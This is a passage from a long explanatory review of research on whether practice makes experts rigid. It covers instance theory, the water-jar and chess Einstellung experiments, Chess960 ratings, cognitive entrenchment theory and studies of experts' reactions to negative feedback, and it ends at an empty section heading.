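Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argues that describing automatic skill as the gradual withdrawal of attention explains little without an account of what people learn. He proposes that they learn solutions to individual problems. A beginner uses a general method that works for any problem of a given type. Each time she deals with a problem, her memory stores a separate record, or instance, of it. When the problem comes up again, she starts the general method while memory retrieves past solutions, and she responds with whichever answer arrives first.

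Children learn to add this way. They first work out 4 + 3 by counting, and after enough repetitions they remember 7. They can still count if they need to, but memory is faster.

Having more instances makes memory more likely to finish first. Suppose that any one stored answer has a 10 per cent chance of arriving before the general method finishes. With n stored answers, the chance that at least one arrives in time is

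1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 10 per cent for one stored answer, 65 per cent for ten, and over 99 per cent for fifty.

In one of Logan's tasks, people do arithmetic with the alphabet. D + 3 is G, because G is three letters after D. If an experimenter changed the rule so that counting began with the letter itself, D + 3 would equal F. Someone who had answered D + 3 fifty times would probably retrieve G before she finished counting. But if she had never seen K + 4, she would have no stored answer to retrieve, and she could count under the new rule as well as anyone.

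Logan's theory therefore predicts that the harm will occur in familiar cases. In Anderson's theory, an old procedure applies to any case that meets its conditions, even one the person has never seen. If a deep change hurts an expert equally on familiar and unfamiliar cases, stored answers can't be the whole explanation.

Response times are less useful for choosing between the theories. They usually fall with practice along a curve called a power function, steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Anderson derives that curve from the growth of strength and Logan from the growing number of instances, so observing it doesn't favour either theory.

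### Experiments that create the habit

The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that a habit can form in minutes. He asked people to measure out a quantity of water using jars of different sizes. In an invented example, the jars hold 14, 32 and 4 litres and the goal is 10 litres. One method is to fill the 32-litre jar, pour off 14 litres, and then pour off 4 litres twice. A shorter method is to fill the 14-litre jar and pour off 4 litres.

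In an experiment summarised by Bilalić and colleagues, people first solved five problems that could all be solved by the same method. The next two could be solved by that method or a simpler one, and over 80 per cent of people failed to notice the simpler one. They then received a problem that only the simpler method could solve, and 64 per cent failed it. In a comparison group that had skipped the first five problems, only 5 per cent failed.

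This is the classic demonstration of the Einstellung effect, which researchers later studied in chess players. The gap between 64 and 5 per cent is very large, but it is hard to attribute to a strongly learned procedure, since people had used the method only a handful of times. They may have reasonably concluded that every problem in the series had the same solution. If so, part of the effect comes from what people expect of a task and can be explained without long practice.

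In *Negative Transfer Errors in Sequential Skills*, Woltz, Gardner and Bell (2000) gave people longer practice at carrying out several operations in the right order. They found that more training led to more errors on new sequences that resembled the practised ones. People made these errors about as quickly as they gave correct answers to familiar sequences, and they seemed not to notice the mistakes. This is close to the evidence needed to support the account of bridge players, because the errors increased with practice and took the form of the old procedure.

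An earlier study from the same group, *Memory for Order of Operations in the Acquisition and Transfer of Sequential Cognitive Skills*, bears on whether people had learned procedures or individual answers. In three experiments on sequences of number computations, people's memory for a general order of operations mattered more than their memory for the order used with particular numbers. The general memory developed fairly early in practice and seemed to underlie errors like those in Luchins's experiment. This favours Anderson's account over Logan's, because people were applying an old sequence to numbers whose answers they had not stored.

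Some evidence also suggests that attention is involved. Gardner, Gyll and Woltz (2000) measured several abilities and examined which ones were associated with such errors. The main problem appeared to be difficulty disengaging attention from familiar operations. This evidence is correlational, so it can't show that the difficulty caused the errors.

### Rules that become easier in only one direction

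Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, tested procedures and stored answers together. Students memorised eight facts, such as that skydiving took place on Saturday at 5 p.m. and then on Monday at 4 p.m. Each fact was an example of a rule, in this case that the second session is two days later and one hour earlier in the day. The students then saw one time for a sport and had to work out the other. At first they practised most or all of the rules in only one direction, either from the first time to the second or from the second to the first. The researchers then added the reverse direction for two rules at a time until, on the last day, the students practised all eight both ways.

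A person who knows the rule as a stated fact can apply it equally well forward or backward. A production rule for working forward doesn't help with working backward, so Anderson's theory predicts that a difference between the two directions will develop with practice. Logan's theory predicts no such difference, because a person who remembers a pair of times can use either one to recall the other.

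The difference did develop after roughly 50 uses of a rule. On the last day of the second experiment, students took about 6.5 seconds on average to answer. For rules with the most one-way practice, they took 0.6 seconds longer in the less practised direction. For rules they had practised both ways from early on, the difference was only 0.04 seconds. By then they had forgotten 37 per cent of the original examples, yet they made errors on only 3 per cent of the problems. They can't always have been working from the examples they first memorised.

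But the students were also faster on problems that the researchers repeated, which suggests that they retrieved some answers from memory. In the third experiment, one repeated problem made up half of the problems for each rule for some students. On the new problems, these students made errors 7.7 per cent of the time in the practised direction and 10.3 per cent in the other, compared with 3.3 and 3.7 per cent for students who never had a repeated problem. Some of the extra errors were answers to the repeated problem.

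Anderson and colleagues concluded that skill draws on examples, stated rules, production rules and retrieved answers, and that no single learning mechanism explains it. Their evidence on changed rules is indirect because no rule changed in their study. Students were about half a second slower when they worked backward, but doing so gave them no reason to produce a wrong answer. The small delay also shows that people may slow down only slightly when a habit merely fails to help.

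### When the old method still works

A card-game experiment suggests that practice doesn't make everyone persist. For *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2021) recruited 480 people at a music festival in southern Italy. Each person exchanged cards on a tablet, trying to get a particular card to the target position in as few moves as possible. The game has two strategies, and the starting cards determine which is shorter. The researchers trained each person in one strategy by giving them 16 hands on which it was always shorter. The next 16 hands were a mixture.

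Only about a quarter of the players who got past the training hands used the trained strategy on at least three-quarters of the later hands. These "routinised" players were faster than the rest. Among people who had learned the strategy well, they took 28 seconds per hand, compared with 37 for the others. They also used slightly more moves, 6.2 compared with 5.9, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Among people who had not learned the strategy well, the routinised players completed more hands.

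The results don't fit a simple link between mastery and persistence either. Six per cent of the people trained on the harder of the two strategies mastered it, compared with 14 per cent for the easier one. Yet 35 per cent of those who went on from the harder strategy became routinised, compared with 19 per cent for the easier one. If persistence came only from learning a procedure well, we would expect more of it with the easier strategy.

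This was a weaker test than a deep rule change, because the trained strategy still solved every hand and only took extra moves. The researchers also assigned the training but didn't control who became routinised, so those who kept to one strategy may have been faster, or in more of a hurry, from the beginning.

### Feedback, time pressure and recovery

The three accounts agree that old habits can outlast a rule, but they imply different things about what should help.

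| Account | Feedback that the old response is wrong | Less time to respond | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Weakens the old procedure, if strength depends on results as well as use | More old responses in any case that meets the old conditions | Slower after longer practice with the old rule |
| Shiffrin and Schneider | Doesn't stop old targets from attracting attention | Less chance for a deliberate search to succeed | Can be slower than the original learning |
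| Logan | Helps by leading people to correct answers, which memory then stores | More old answers, but only in cases met before | Separate for each case |

The role of feedback in Anderson's theory depends on the version. In ACT*, a procedure's strength mainly reflects how much it has been practiced, and Anderson notes that people get faster with practice even without feedback. In the later version that Bilalić and colleagues describe, people come to prefer procedures that produce better results. Under that version, an expert who keeps losing tricks with her ace should give up the habit much sooner than the calculation with 10,000 uses suggests.

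Experiments have only partly tested whether feedback prevents the harm from a rule change. Shiffrin and Schneider told people about the change and signalled every error with a tone, but performance still fell below the untrained level. So knowledge and feedback together don't prevent the harm, at least in a fast visual task. There was no comparison group without the tone, so it is unclear how much the tone helped.

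Bilalić and colleagues point out that people usually notice negative transfer because their performance suffers, and can then correct it. In the water-jar problems with two solutions, the old method still gave a right answer, so people had no reason to look for another, and more than 80 per cent missed the shorter solution. When the old method stopped working, a smaller share, 64 per cent, failed to find a solution. We would expect a drop if failure prompts people to search. But the comparison is rough, because the problems came in a fixed order and missing a shorter solution isn't the same as finding none.

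Time pressure is the least tested of the three. A proper test would require changing a rule and giving some people longer to respond than others. Attanasi and colleagues suggest that their 25-minute limit encouraged people to keep to one strategy, but everyone had the same limit. After the switch in their second experiment, Shiffrin and Schneider doubled how long each display stayed on the screen. People did much better but still showed no sign of regaining automatic detection. The extra time apparently allowed a deliberate search to succeed, although a slower display would make the task easier with or without an old habit.

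The evidence on recovery is better. In Shiffrin and Schneider's first experiment, relearning took more than twice as long as learning. In their second, where people had practiced far more beforehand, relearning had hardly begun after many more trials. This fits the idea that longer practice delays recovery, but the two experiments also used different characters and display times, so practice may not be the only reason. Logan's prediction that each case recovers separately seems incomplete, given the Utah group's evidence that people carry a general sequence over to new items.

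These recovery times probably don't apply directly to bridge. The letters appeared for a fifth of a second, which left almost no time to think about the new rule before responding. A bridge player can look at her ace for half a minute and consider who will lead next. So she may keep feeling drawn to the ace for hundreds of deals and still play the four.

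## Do the most skilled experts suffer most?

If practice strengthens an old procedure, the most practised people should find it hardest to drop. But according to research on expertise, people learn as they improve to distinguish situations that look alike to less skilled people, so the best should be the hardest to mislead. Chess is useful for comparing these predictions because its ratings measure skill over a very wide range.

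According to Bilalić and colleagues, the Elo scale has an average of 1500 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 200 points. Most studies would call both a candidate master rated 2100 and a grandmaster rated 2550 experts, although the candidate master is three standard deviations above average and the grandmaster is more than five.

### A familiar mate that hides a shorter one

In 1990, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma adapted Luchins's water-jar problems to chess. As Bilalić and colleagues describe it, he first gave 12 players four positions that they could win by smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the square the king needs to escape. In the next position, smothered mate still worked, but there were also two shorter wins. Ten players missed both, and the two exceptions were a master and a grandmaster. The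 players then practised one of the shorter wins, and when the position came up again they found that one but still missed the other.

Saariluoma also gave six players positions with a familiar win and a better, less familiar one. They chose the familiar win 67 per cent of the time and the better one 11 per cent. Six other players of similar strength saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar win no longer worked. They found the better win 69 per cent of the time.

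Two exceptions are too few to show that stronger players resist the effect. Only three of the 12 players had ratings above 2100, and Saariluoma asked the players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking for a second one.

Bilalić and colleagues therefore tested 34 much stronger players in their Experiment 1. The players thought aloud and had unlimited time to find the shortest win in a single position. The position allowed a familiar smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the position again with one bishop moved, which ruled out smothered mate. Another 24 players, of average to good club strength, saw only this second version.

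| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the shorter mate when smothered mate also worked | Found it when smothered mate did not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not formally tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not formally tested | 13% |
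| Class C | 0 | Not formally tested | 0% |

Every expert noticed the familiar smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Seeing it first didn't stop the grandmasters from finding the better solution.

Among these experts, the most skilled suffered least, but over the whole range of skill, the losses were largest in the middle. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the first version to a number of players weaker than candidate masters, and all of them failed. The familiar mate made no difference to average (Class C) players, who couldn't find the shorter one even without it, but it took ordinary experts (candidate masters) from 100 per cent to zero. There was still no crossover, because no weaker group did better than the candidate masters on the same position.

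### A loss of three standard deviations

Bilalić and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by comparing experts who had the familiar smothered mate available with weaker players who did about as well without it. International masters scored 50 per cent, close to Class A players' 63 per cent. Masters scored 18 per cent, close to Class B's 13 per cent, and candidate masters scored zero, like Class C. In each pair, the experts were rated three standard deviations higher.

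Three standard deviations are 600 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(600/400)) ≈ 0.03,

or about three points from a hundred games. On this one problem, a familiar idea wiped out an advantage of that size.

The estimate is rough, though, because Class B's 13 per cent was one player out of eight and the masters' 18 per cent was two out of eleven. The match between candidate masters and Class C is even less informative, because players weaker than Class C would presumably also have scored zero. So the candidate masters' true loss could have been larger than three standard deviations.

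The grandmasters' perfect score also came from only six people. Bilalić and colleagues fitted a curve relating rating to success, which gave a grandmaster rated 2550 a 64 per cent chance of finding the shorter mate. At that rate, six grandmasters would all succeed only about 7 per cent of the time. The grandmasters clearly did better than the other groups, but the result doesn't show that they were immune.

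Other experts underestimated the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 players with an average rating of 2231 and asked how many people at each level would find the shorter one. They guessed 86 per cent of international masters, 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters, but the real figures were 50, 18 and 0. People who have seen the shorter mate apparently find it hard to imagine missing it.

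### Blocked, or just satisfied too soon?

Candidate masters took two minutes on average to find the shorter mate when it was the only one. When they already had smothered mate, they typically spent only eight seconds looking for something better. Masters took 44 seconds in the first case and gave up after about eight in the second.

Bilalić and colleagues point out that the successful players searched no longer than the unsuccessful ones. The grandmasters typically needed seven seconds. Persistence therefore can't explain why the grandmasters did better, but speed might. The familiar mate may give a candidate master a reason to stop searching without affecting how well he searches. If he needs two minutes but stops after eight seconds, he will almost certainly fail.

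The familiar solution hurts performance whether it only ends the search early or keeps drawing people's attention back. Making people look for another two minutes should help a great deal in the first case but less in the second. Bilalić and colleagues didn't require anyone to continue searching, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### More ordinary positions

Smothered mate is unusually memorable, so in Experiment 2, Bilalić and colleagues used positions more like those in normal games. They gave 36 other experts five minutes to find the best move in each of five positions. In one, a familiar knight check won material, but a less obvious queen sacrifice forced checkmate.

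On the four harder positions, with a familiar alternative available, international masters and grandmasters found the best move 92 per cent of the time, masters 69 per cent and candidate masters 35 per cent. All the experts who missed a best move found it after the researchers removed the alternative. Class A, B and C players, tested without the alternative, scored 91, 66 and 47 per cent, so its presence again lowered the experts' performance to roughly that of players about three standard deviations weaker.

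Stronger players saw the best move immediately more often, so they may rarely have been tempted by the familiar idea. Bilalić and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases in which a player didn't see the best move immediately, using the three positions where at least some players did see it immediately. The strongest players were also better at getting past the familiar idea in these cases. International masters and grandmasters went on to find the best move in 11 of 12 cases, masters in 13 of 24, and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

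But even the strongest players sometimes failed. In one position, the familiar move led to a forced loss, and three of the 12 international masters and grandmasters missed the best move. The fifth position was much easier, and all 36 experts solved it, while fewer than half of the Class C players did. So whether a familiar move keeps someone from finding a better one seems to depend on how hard the better one is for that person to find. The grandmasters in Experiment 1 might have failed too if the shorter mate had been harder to see.

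Experiment 3 was about strategy. The 12 participants, including five grandmasters, all specialised in the same opening. In the first position, Black's best move was to advance a particular pawn. In the second, White's bishop stood on a different square, which made the advance a mistake. The specialists knew this and solved both positions. In the third, the bishop was on the same square as in the second, but one of White's knights had also moved and could no longer reach the square from which it would challenge Black's plan, so the pawn advance was good again.

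Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the other seven players did. Most of the players considered the advance but rejected it. The best players also disliked the other plans, so they re-examined the advance more closely and noticed what the knight's new position had changed. This experiment is the closest of the three to a rule change, because a previously reliable warning sign no longer was.

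### Why more experience might help

Bilalić and colleagues propose that a player first recalls a move from memory, then checks it by briefly searching for a better one. Grandmasters have an advantage at both stages because they remember more of the rare patterns and judge more accurately where a move will lead.

More practice doesn't fully explain the advantage at the first stage. In the simplified formula from the previous section, a procedure's strength is the square root of the number of times a player has used it. If a candidate master has used the familiar idea 400 times and the rare one 4 times, the strengths are 20 and 2, so the rare idea comes to mind first about 9 per cent of the time. For a grandmaster who has used each idea ten times as often, the strengths are about 63 and 6, and the chance is still about 9 per cent. Yet the strongest players in Experiment 2 saw the rarer move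 immediately in half of the cases.

Bilalić and colleagues say template theory can explain this better. A template is a large chunk with open slots for details that vary. Players with many finely distinguished templates can recognise that a position needs the rare idea, even though the common one has worked far more often.

This explanation also shows why the results may not apply to changed rules. Bilalić and colleagues did not change the rules of chess. Smothered mate still won, and a grandmaster's greater experience had also included more exposure to the better solution. If the knight moved differently, that experience would have given her more practice with the old move and none with the new one. The experiments therefore test flexibility within a familiar game, which may or may not help a person adapt to a different one.

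### Psychologists and firefighters

Bilalić and colleagues raise the possibility that chess players are more flexible than experts in more repetitive work, because they meet new positions in almost every game. They reply that skilled typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and that expert table tennis players can adjust the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. These are signs of control, but interrupting a habit is easier than replacing it.

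Better evidence comes from clinical psychology. Kam's *Diagnostic decision-making in anomalous and dynamic environments along the continuum of expertise* compared people ranging from first-year psychology undergraduates to practising psychologists. In the first experiment, 276 participants, divided into seven groups by expertise, diagnosed cases, some of which contained anomalous information. Accuracy rose with expertise, and the anomalies did not change that trend. The more expert participants were also better at ranking useful information above useless information.

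The second experiment, with 272 participants in six groups, was closer to the chess traps because early information in a case pointed toward a diagnosis that later information contradicted. People with more expertise were more willing to change their diagnoses as new facts came in, although we might expect an experienced psychologist to settle on the first diagnosis because she has seen it so often.

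Kam's groups included real beginners and were far larger than those in the chess experiments. But here, too, the rules stayed the same. A misleading first symptom is a normal part of clinical work, and learning not to trust it too much is part of becoming good at diagnosis. Her results would be more relevant to rule changes if, for example, she had redefined a disorder and asked people to apply the new criteria.

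Bilalić and colleagues also describe a 2000 study by Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner, in which experts on bush fires made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context of the problem. Only the most senior expert solved the problem that confused the rest. This matches the chess results, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one person.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

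In the 1980s, Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki proposed that skilled people differ in the kind of expertise they have, as well as in how much. *Reuse and Recycle* (Paletz, Kim and colleagues, 2013) explains their distinction between routine and adaptive experts. Routine experts solve familiar problems quickly and accurately, and much of what they do has become automatic. These problems can be complex, and even surgery can be routine in this sense. Adaptive experts can do all this, but they also know when a usual method won't work and how to change it.

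Two cooks can make equally good bread even though one just follows a recipe exactly and the other also knows what each ingredient does. Tasting their bread wouldn't reveal this difference. But if the shop runs out of their usual flour, only the second cook can work out how much water to use with a different one.

As Paletz and colleagues summarise it, Hatano and Inagaki named three conditions that favour adaptive expertise: practice in situations that vary significantly, a culture that values understanding and not just results, and few external rewards, such as bonuses, so that people feel free to experiment. Without these conditions, practice tends to produce routine expertise.

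A small 2002 study by Barnett and Koslowski supports the first two. They gave business consultants, restaurant managers and college students unfamiliar problems about running a restaurant. The consultants did best, even though the managers knew much more about restaurants. The managers tended to rely on their particular experiences, while the consultants used general concepts such as a target market.

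One explanation is that consultants have more varied practice because they advise many kinds of business. But Barnett and Koslowski didn't assign people to careers, and people who reason well about unfamiliar businesses may be more likely to become consultants. Answering hypothetical questions about someone else's business is also close to a consultant's daily work. To test whether varied practice is the cause, researchers would need to train similar people in different ways and then give them all the same new problem.

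Paletz and colleagues studied the scientists who directed NASA's two Mars rovers in 2004. At the start, the team of more than 100 people spent 8.5 hours a day in planning meetings. After 90 days they needed 2 to 2.5 hours, and they were still doing inventive work. Measures of routine and adaptive expertise both rose over the mission, so becoming faster doesn't have to make a group rigid. But the study covered one exceptional team and had no comparison group, so it can't show which conditions made the team adaptable.

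The distinction may help explain why the best chess players did so well, since grandmasters have had to deal with many strong opponents trying to surprise them. It is less useful for prediction unless researchers can identify adaptive experts before the task changes. If they apply the label afterwards to whoever copes, adaptive experts will cope better by definition.

### Shuffling the pieces

Chess960 comes closer to a real change in the game. It keeps all the usual rules but shuffles the pieces on each player's back row. Bobby Fischer proposed it in 1996 to reduce the importance of memorised openings, and organisers now also use the names Fischer Random and Freestyle Chess. ChessBase's *Quantifying complexity in Chess960* lists three restrictions on the shuffle: a player's bishops must start on squares of opposite colours, the king must start between the rooks, and the two sides must mirror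 each other.

The name comes from the number of starting positions these restrictions allow. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to place the bishops. The queen can then go on any of the six remaining squares, and the knights on any two of the last five, which gives 10 possibilities. The rooks and king fill the last three squares in the only order allowed. That makes

16 × 6 × 10 = 960.

The shuffle removes knowledge that strong players rely on heavily. In *Quantifying human performance in chess*, a study of more than 120 million games, Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston (2022) found that experts tend to specialise in a few openings, while beginners try a wider variety. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) call such memorised sequences single-use knowledge, because each is useful in only one situation. With 960 possible starts, most of these sequences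 never come up.

Most other chess knowledge still applies. The pieces move as before, and the same endgames are won or drawn. ChessBase's *Classical chess or Fischer Random?* argues that by White's 20th move it is often hard to tell which version of the game a position came from. Bilalic (2010) found that experts kept their advantage over novices in visual search tasks even on completely random boards.

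Chess960 can also make a few old habits wrong. For example, moving the pawn in front of the king opens a path for a bishop in its usual position, but not for one that starts in the corner. Mostly, though, shuffling the pieces makes experts' knowledge useless rather than misleading. Chess960 is therefore a milder test than the altered bridge game. It is better for showing how much experts depend on memorised openings than for showing how they cope when a good strategy becomes a bad one.

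### The best players mostly stay the best

The first Freestyle rating list, from June 2025, had the same top three as standard chess in the same order. *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings* (TarjeiJS, 2025) reports that Magnus Carlsen led with 2909 points, ahead of Hikaru Nakamura with 2818 and Fabiano Caruana with 2804. The list covered 578 players and drew on slow games from five major events over more than a year.

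One exception lower down was Gukesh Dommaraju, the world champion in standard chess, who ranked 26th, 21 places below his standard rank. The ratings were close together, so a small difference in rating could mean a large difference in rank. Vincent Keymer, in sixth place, had 2766 points to Gukesh's 2701, which would give Keymer an expected score of only about 59 per cent against him. Gukesh's standard results were also getting worse. By October he had fallen out of the top ten in standard chess as well, according to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025).

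The similarity between the two lists may be partly artificial. Carlsen began the Freestyle list at 2830 and gained 79 points in 14 months. If the organisers based everyone's starting rating on their standard rating, the first Freestyle list would resemble the standard one even if the shuffle had made a difference.

Tournament results don't have this problem. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2026) reports that Carlsen won the 2026 Freestyle world championship by beating Caruana 2.5–1.5 in the final. He had also finished first in the preliminary stage, with 4.5 points from seven games, but three players were only half a point behind him. In the final, he won the decisive game from a lost position.

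A single event is weak evidence. Carlsen won all nine of his games at the 2025 festival in Karlsruhe, including six against grandmasters ranked in the world's top 50, but Keymer and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave finished ahead of him at the festival's next edition, according to FIDE's *Vincent Keymer wins Freestyle Chess Open*. Nakamura, not Carlsen, won an earlier championship in the same variant, according to Popular Science's *A simple rule variation could move chess out of a stalemate*.

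These results show no sign of a crossover at the top. But nearly all the players are elite, so the results don't show whether grandmasters lose more than club players when the starting position changes. To find out, researchers could compare the same pairs of players in both games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent in standard chess. If such players scored only 85 per cent in Chess960, their lead would have shrunk but would still be very large. Repeating the comparison at different levels would show whether the lead shrinks most for grandmasters, who have the most opening knowledge to lose, or for ordinary experts, as in the smothered-mate experiment.

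## What does the theory of cognitive entrenchment claim, and has it been tested?

The strongest chess players got past a familiar idea more often than ordinary experts did, so experts don't simply become more rigid as their skill grows. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, the management researcher Erik Dane (2010) proposes that some experts become rigid because of cognitive entrenchment, which he defines as a high level of stability in a person's domain schemas. He argues that expertise tends to produce entrenchment, but that the right working conditions and habits of attention can prevent it.

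### From larger schemas to stable ones

Trinh (2019) summarises the argument in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*. As novices become experts, their schemas grow larger, more detailed and more accurate, and the ideas in them become more closely connected. Years of use reinforce and stabilise the schemas. Experts then settle on what they regard as the best way to solve a problem and are unlikely to change it.

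Connections make a schema harder to revise because changing one idea means checking every idea that depends on it. Suppose everyone at a bank believes that local house prices never fall for long. An experienced loan officer uses this belief to decide how large a deposit to ask for, judge which borrowers are safe, and estimate how much the bank would recover by selling a house. If prices collapse, she has to rethink most of how she lends, while a trainee who hasn't yet based other judgments on the belief only has to replace it.

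The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of ideas. A schema with n ideas can have up to

n(n − 1)/2

links between pairs of them. That is 10 links for five ideas and 1,225 for fifty. Nobody's schema links everything to everything, but an expert who knows ten times as much as a novice could easily have far more than ten times as many connections to check.

Dane expects stable schemas to reduce flexibility in solving problems, adapting to change, and coming up with creative ideas. The loan officer might miss an unusual way to arrange a loan, keep lending on the old terms after prices fall, or suggest only small variations on the bank's existing products.

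The part of the argument about repeated use overlaps with Anderson's account, in which practice strengthens a procedure. But the part about connections implies that if two experts have used a rule equally often, the one with more ideas that depend on it should find it harder to give up. An experiment that held practice constant in this way could distinguish entrenchment from habit.

Connections might also make experts more flexible instead of less. Kam found that people with more expertise in psychology were more willing to change a diagnosis, and suggests that this is because experts' schemas are more densely connected. The loan officer might see trouble coming before the trainee does, because falling prices conflict with many other things she expects, and she might have other ideas to fall back on. Both effects could be real, since a connection can help someone notice that an idea is wrong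 and still make the idea harder to replace. But Kam's explanation is a hypothesis, so her results don't settle which effect is larger.

### How experts might avoid entrenchment

Dane names two moderators, conditions that strengthen or weaken the link between expertise and entrenchment. The first is a changing task environment. An expert whose cases keep breaking the usual pattern has to keep revising her schema, so no single version is reinforced for decades without interruption. A loan officer who has worked through two housing crashes has already had to stop basing her lending rules on the belief that prices always recover.

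The second is attention to matters outside the domain. An officer who also helps run a hospital spends less time rehearsing her ideas about lending. She also meets people who connect causes and risks differently, and may bring some of their thinking back to the bank.

A simple equation shows what the moderators are supposed to do. Let S be the stability of a person's schemas, X her expertise, C how much her task environment changes, and O how much attention she gives to matters outside her domain. Then

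S = a + X(b − cC − dO),

where a is the stability of a complete beginner's schemas and b, c and d are positive numbers. If C and O are both zero, each extra unit of expertise adds b to stability. As they rise, it adds less, and if they rise far enough it adds nothing. This is the sense in which Dane concludes that experts can avoid the loss of flexibility without giving up their expertise.

The first moderator resembles the varied practice that Hatano and Inagaki thought would produce adaptive expertise. The second has a more obvious drawback, because spending time on other subjects leaves less time for becoming a better expert. Its effect is also hard to test by observation, because people who seek out other interests may already have been flexible.

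### Dane did not run an experiment

Dane's article is a theory paper that draws on existing studies of expertise and reports no experiment of his own. A post on Law Department Management Blog, *The more lawyers become experts, possibly, the less cognitively flexible they become*, correctly describes it as theory-based, but other popular accounts make it sound like an empirical study. A web page titled *cognitive entrenchment* credits Dane with having "demonstrated" that experts often do worse than novices on tasks that require flexible thinking in their own domain. In a passage on the quotation site Quotewise, the psychologist Adam Grant writes that Dane "finds" that people become more entrenched as they gain expertise. Grant then writes, more fairly, that Dane "points to" studies of bridge players and accountants.

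The evidence comes from two investigations, the bridge study and the tax study. Dane's article isn't a third, because it reports no experiment and instead tries to explain results like theirs. A theory should account for the results that prompted it, so researchers can test this one only with results that Dane didn't already have.

Researchers also need to measure entrenchment separately from performance. Labelling experts entrenched or adaptive only after seeing whether they adapt is circular. A practised procedure, rather than entrenchment, could have caused a failure to adapt.

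A researcher could measure stability by having experts rate how closely pairs of ideas in their field go together, telling them about a change that should alter some of those ratings, and asking them to rate the pairs again. An expert whose ratings barely changed would have a stable schema. The researcher could then check whether experts with more stable schemas did worse on the changed task. Trinh wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet tested Dane's two moderators or quantified cognitive entrenchment in organisations.

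### Experts with a reputation to protect

Trinh suspected that experts can often adapt but are unwilling to. People expect experts to be confident and consistent, so experts who change their minds or try something new risk looking incompetent. They may therefore develop what psychologists call a performance goal orientation, a concern with showing how able they are. Psychologists distinguish this from a learning goal orientation, a concern with getting better, though a person can have both.

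To test this, Trinh surveyed employees of a large health services organisation in the American Midwest and asked their colleagues to rate them. After she removed people with too few ratings or ratings that disagreed too much, 57 employees and 118 raters remained. She measured flexibility using employees' ratings of their own adaptability, their colleagues' ratings of it, and a ranking test. For each of eight situations, such as starting something new, employees ranked four possible responses, such as relying on feelings or analysing the situation. Someone who gave the same ranking every time scored 0, and scores rose towards 1 as the rankings varied more.

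The table gives the estimated change in each measure for every extra point of expertise on a seven-point scale, with the employee's sex held constant. An asterisk marks statistically significant results.

| Who rated the employee's expertise | Ranking test (0 to 1) | Employee's own rating of adaptability (1 to 7) | Colleagues' rating of adaptability (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | −0.07* | +0.36* | −0.08 |
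| Colleagues | +0.03 | −0.12 | +0.80* |

Only one of the six results shows experts being less flexible. People who rated themselves as more expert varied their rankings less, although they also considered themselves more adaptable. Trinh thinks the ranking test may be the most accurate of the three measures, because people don't simply rate how good they are. But more varied rankings score higher whether or not the variety is useful. A nurse who always analyses the situation first would score badly, even if that were the best thing to do in all eight situations.

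The ratings also have problems. Employees' ratings of their own expertise barely correlated with their colleagues' ratings of it (0.10). Colleagues' ratings of a person's humility and adaptability had a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that they were mostly recording their overall opinion of that person. Both employees' and colleagues' ratings of expertise averaged above 6 out of 7, so the study had few people who could stand in for novices.

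Trinh found partial support for her explanation. People who rated themselves as more expert had stronger performance goals, and those goals were linked to slightly lower self-ratings of adaptability but slightly higher ratings from colleagues. Trinh suggests that colleagues may mistake an effort to do well and hide weaknesses for adaptability.

Trinh then ran 18 analyses to test whether learning goals or humility changed these links. Learning goals did in one of six analyses, and humility did in five of twelve. Strong performance goals generally went with less adaptability among less humble experts and more adaptability among humbler ones. At the 10 per cent significance level she used, we would expect about two of 18 independent analyses to be significant by chance. She found six, but her analyses weren't independent because they reused the same people and ratings. She describes the study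 as exploratory.

The study doesn't test Dane's account of schemas, since Trinh didn't measure them. She objects that his theory can't explain why experts at the same level in the same field differ in flexibility. But his moderators are meant to explain such differences, since two equally skilled experts can work in different conditions and have different interests outside their field.

Experiments provide better evidence that reputation, or at least self-image, can make experts rigid. *Expertise as a Liability?*, from Rutgers, describes six studies by Sanghoon Kang and Jerry Kim of how people respond when they learn they were wrong. In the laboratory studies, baseball fans and other people predicted pitch results, while experienced investors and college students judged business start-ups. The researchers counted how often people were overly precise, meaning they claimed more certainty than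 they should have.

At first, the experts (fans and investors) did this 16.3 per cent of the time and the novices 22.4 per cent. After negative feedback, the experts' rate rose to 27.1 per cent and the novices' fell to 13.2 per cent. A lower rate is better, so the experts did better than the novices before the feedback and worse after it.

Kang and Kim attribute the experts' response to a threat to their identity as experts. They also found that experts who first wrote a short paragraph about values that mattered to them became less overconfident after negative feedback and learned from it. Schema stability can't easily explain this, because writing about values doesn't change what a person knows about baseball or start-ups.

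This doesn't rule out entrenchment after a rule change, because the rules in these experiments stayed the same. But a deep rule change also makes experts suddenly fail at something they are proud of, so some of the bridge experts' early trouble could have come from their reaction to playing badly. A researcher could check this by having half of the players write about their values before the rules change. If the writing made no difference, self-image would be a less likely cause.

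### Bankers on the boards of banks

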